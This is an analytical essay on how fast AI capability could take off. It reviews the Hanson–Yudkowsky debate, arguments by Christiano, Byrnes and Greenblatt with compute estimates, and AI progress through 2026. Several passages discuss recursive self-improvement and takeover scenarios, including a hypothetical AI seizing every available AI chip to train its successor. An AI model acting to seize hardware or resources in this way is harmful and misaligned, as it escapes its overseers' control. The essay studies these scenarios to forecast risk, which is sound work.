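Hanson preferred to compare AI with three events that greatly sped up growth: the arrival of humans, farming and industry. Humans displaced their closest rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over land, and the other half from neighbours copying and interbreeding with them. Edinburgh gained from being an early centre of the Industrial Revolution, but it didn't take over the world, because it needed trading partners and other places could copy it. The gains were shared more widely each time,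 which Hanson attributed mainly to information becoming harder to keep in one place.

He also pointed out that dozens of new influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had sped up suddenly and lastingly only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more new influence, so he saw little reason to expect it to cause a fourth speedup.

Three events are a very small sample, and Yudkowsky complained that everyone in such debates picks the comparison that suits them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he tries to analyse the causes instead. He asks how much further an AI could improve by reinvesting each improvement in itself, and illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, whose behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to.

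For AI, k would be the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, an improvement of one unit leads to another of half a unit, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is 1 or more, improvement continues until something runs out. The first reactor had a k of just 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky says Hanson thinks that k is slightly above 1 for the whole world economy and that no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky himself thinks k could be far above 1 for one AI.

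As evidence, he argues that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from earlier apes to *Homo erectus*, so improving a mind didn't seem to get much harder at each stage. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns evolution's returns, and the returns for human engineers or AI systems might be quite different. Even if we knew that the principles of intelligence were simple, we still wouldn't know k. If they were very simple, an AI that had all of them might have little left to discover about its own design, and further gains would have to come from more hardware.

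Getting more hardware takes time. When the world had fewer than a million high-end AI chips, Cannell estimated that together they could perform about 10^26 operations a day. If a human-level system took 10^26 operations to train and the next level took ten times as many, an AI that had seized every chip would still need ten days to train its successor. There are many more chips now, but an AI would have trouble seizing them all. The estimate doesn't apply if a better method reduces the computing needed, so the argument depends on whether such a method exists.

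Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about the probabilities than one would expect from their arguments. According to a summary in their book, Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 10%. Hanson thought the scenario required growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude in about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he expected years of work before the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the takeoff itself lasted two years.

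Hanson also accepted that a jump was possible in one case. Researchers might someday scan a human brain and run it as a computer model. The model would be useless until it was correct, even if it was very close, and would then work as well as a person. If computing was already cheap by then, the first group to succeed could quickly make many copies. This case meets the conditions for the second and third steps, because the design fails until it is complete and there is enough cheap hardware to run it. The model also gets its knowledge from the scanned brain. So Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky was largely about whether hand-written AI would share these features.

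The audience at the 2011 debate mostly became less certain, with twenty fewer people taking a side afterward. Yudkowsky led by 45 votes to 40 before the debate, and Hanson led by 33 to 32 after it.

### Worse versions usually come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated Yudkowsky about takeoff speeds in 2021, argues that if a method will someday be extremely valuable, a worse version is usually worth something already. Companies invest in the worse version and improve it, so they have used up many of the easy gains by the time the best version arrives. On this view, the world economy would double over some four-year period before it ever doubled in a single year. Everyone would notice the four-year doubling, since it requires growth of about 19% a year.

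Byrnes (2025) argues against Christiano in *Foom & Doom 1*, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defends a view similar to Christiano's in the comments. Greenblatt expects the first working version of any new method to be inefficient. Suppose it needs 10,000 times as much computing power as the final version. If the final version will run on one gaming GPU, a company with 10,000 of them can build a comparable system long before anyone can do it at home. He expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to have automated large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

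He also estimates how much more compute it takes to go from skilled human ability to ability far beyond the best human's. He measures ability in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people vary. In the game of Go, he puts a skilled player 2 SD above the median player and a strongly superhuman program 7.5 SD above, a gap of 5.5 SD. The compute needed to close that gap depends on how much ability rises with each tenfold increase in compute.

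| Gain from ten times the compute | Extra compute needed for 5.5 SD |
|---|---|
| 6 SD | 8 times |
| 4 SD | 24 times |
| 2 SD | 560 times |
| 1.2 SD | 38,000 times |

Greenblatt thinks DeepMind's Go programs gained about 2 to 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. For AI in general, he expects about 1.2 SD per tenfold increase when it reaches the level of top humans, though he can imagine 4 to 6. A team that had trained its system on 100 chips could probably rent 2,400 and increase its compute 24-fold within days. A 38,000-fold increase would take 3.8 million chips, and the team would first have to build data centres or find a more efficient method. The same new principle could therefore bring a sudden jump or a slow climb, depending on how much ability each tenfold increase in compute adds, which has nothing to do with how simple the principle is.

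The history of investment is some evidence for Christiano's side. If AI were going to stay unimpressive until a small group found the answer, we would have little reason to expect enormous spending beforehand. Greenblatt thinks the spending that has happened is about twice as likely if progress is gradual than if it comes in a sudden jump. That is a modest update, which should lower someone's confidence in a sudden jump from 90% to about 82%.

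### A method that nobody notices until it works

Byrnes accepts that sudden breakthroughs are rare where there is a lot of money to be made. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He also argues that a solution may be elegant even if it takes a very long time to find, and mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote.

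He expects another exception in AI because he thinks the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody has worked out and that language models lack. Once a program based on that algorithm does anything that looks like progress towards AGI, he guesses that superintelligence will be only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years, the longest he expects this stage to last. At the low end, a single training run might go from the first signs of progress to superintelligence within a week. *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, allows millions of person-years of work for the same progress.

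In this forecast, the jump would seem sudden largely because the method could improve steadily for years before most people noticed. Language models were useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like learner would start from scratch, as AlphaZero did, and few people would use it or invest in it while it was worse than language models. Byrnes thinks it would be nearly finished by the time it could do something impressive that language models couldn't.

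This is a good answer to Christiano's point about investment. A worse version would exist, but it would be worth very little while something better was already for sale.

Byrnes gives further reasons why the last stage would be short. Engineers could give the system more neurons, run it faster, and make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 neuroscience papers, which would be much easier to use once somebody understood the main idea. He challenges people who expect slow progress to name a bottleneck that would let the new method produce impressive results but keep it from reaching superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work.

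He doesn't think the AI needs to improve itself for any of this to happen. He thinks that by the time an AI is very good at AI research, it will already be very good at everything else, so the critical stage will be over.

Greenblatt suggests that efficiency would be the bottleneck. The first systems built on a new principle might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and he expects closing that gap to take a while. He also points out that most of what matters in a language model would fit into a 30-page guide, yet the models took many years of research and development. A new principle could also be simple and still take years to develop.

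The two also disagree about whether a new method could borrow from the old one. Greenblatt expects engineers to combine an early brain-like learner with a language model, or to train it on human text. Either would make the learner useful sooner, so people would notice it while it was still weak. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way. When Bob says something Alice doesn't understand, she learns more by asking "huh?" than by repeating his words in similar situations. He may be right about people, but engineers usually try such combinations anyway, and one success would be enough to attract money and attention.

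Another commenter argues that natural selection mostly keeps changes that help straight away, so the brain's algorithm should consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find a few, build a weak AGI, and then need years to find the rest. But a third commenter replies that people who copy a finished design may add its parts in a different order. Engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but somebody who copied a modern one piece by piece might have nothing that worked until the last piece was in place. That makes the second step of the argument more plausible for a team that copies the brain than for one that builds up from working programs.

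Cannell doubts that a much better algorithm exists. Evolution reached similar solutions in several distant branches of the animal kingdom, and AI researchers later rediscovered them. A method thousands of times more efficient would have to be unlike anything evolution or researchers have found. This is reasonable evidence against a radically different method, but people still learn from about 50,000 times fewer words than a large language model. Something in the brain is more efficient at learning, unless evolution built in what the model has to learn from the extra words.

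Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance that a team with the equivalent of fewer than 32 high-end chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks. This assumes that nobody else builds powerful AI first and that governments don't hold other developers back. He thinks a less extreme jump is more likely, and gives a 10% chance that one equal to at least two years of ordinary progress will happen before AI can fully automate AI research. He calls these rough impressions that he might revise, but they are useful because he estimates the chance of a sudden jump separately from the chance that a small team builds superintelligence first.

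### The record from 2012 to 2026

AI Impacts, a research group that has studied discontinuities in past technologies, measures a jump as Greenblatt does, in years of progress at the earlier rate. AlexNet was a discontinuity by this measure. The best error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 percentage points. AlexNet cut it to 15.3% in 2012, a further 10.5 points, or more than four years of progress at the earlier rate. Two contests are a poor basis for a trend, but three people had clearly produced a jump. However, the jump was in one skill, recognizing images, and most of the leading teams were using the same kind of network a year later.

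The transformer was a more important idea, but it made less difference at first. In 2017 it was only modestly better than earlier translation systems, and its full value appeared over several years, as training runs grew. This is what Christiano's argument predicts. A worse version came first, and companies saw its value and spent heavily on improving it.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers produced a faster change. DeepSeek's R1-Zero more than quadrupled its score on a difficult mathematics contest in a single training run. OpenAI had announced a similarly trained model only four months earlier, so its lead was short.

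Sharp gains in ability can also come from steady underlying improvement. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer's prediction error fell smoothly as training compute grew. But many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps. If a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will succeed less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it will succeed 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at the final result would see a useless system become reliable without any new principle.

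Mathematics has changed faster than almost anything else, and the change is a discontinuity by historical standards. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result came from an unreleased model, which may have used an unpublished method, so nobody outside the companies knows for certain whether a new principle lay behind it. But scale clearly played a part, and mathematics suits the methods already known to work, because software can check proofs. Buckmaster and Alpöge had their breakthrough before OpenAI began, so if there was a secret principle, more than one group probably had it.

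These events don't fit either side of the 2011 debate very well.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a system capable? | A few deep insights | A vast amount of content | A short design that learns vast content |
| Where does the content come from? | The AI reads it | Many people and firms build it up | The AI reads what many people wrote |
| Who gets there first? | One project | No one by much | A few large companies, close together |
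| How fast is the change? | Weeks to two years | Gradual | Years overall, but months in some fields |

Yudkowsky was right that one general design could absorb much of human knowledge from the internet. He was wrong to expect that little data and computing would be enough, at least for existing systems. Hanson was right that big companies and falling hardware costs would matter more than a lone inventor. But in 2011 he gave new architectures little credit for AI's progress, and the transformer has since made a large difference.

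Yudkowsky's 2021 predictions have done less well. He told Ngo that a future GPT might hold its own in an argument with an economics professor and still be unable to do science. He suspected that without general intelligence, such systems would remain worse at science than even the least able people. The strongest models now prove theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Either these models have general intelligence, and it came through years of visible progress at several large companies, or a system can do original research without it, and Yudkowsky expected neither.

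The same results weaken Byrnes's claim that imitating human text gives language models a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. Language models have passed that ceiling in mathematics with the help of reinforcement learning. His forecast could still come true, because it is about a method nobody has found yet. But he has less reason to expect language models to fall short of what that method could do.

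Better language models also raise the standard that a method based on a new principle has to meet before anyone notices it, so more of its progress could stay hidden. Once the method worked, its owners could scale it up at once, because the data centres, the text and the AI agents for the engineering would already exist. These changes make a sudden jump more likely than it was in 2011. But competitors would have the same resources, and in the Navier–Stokes case a rumour was enough to make one start work.
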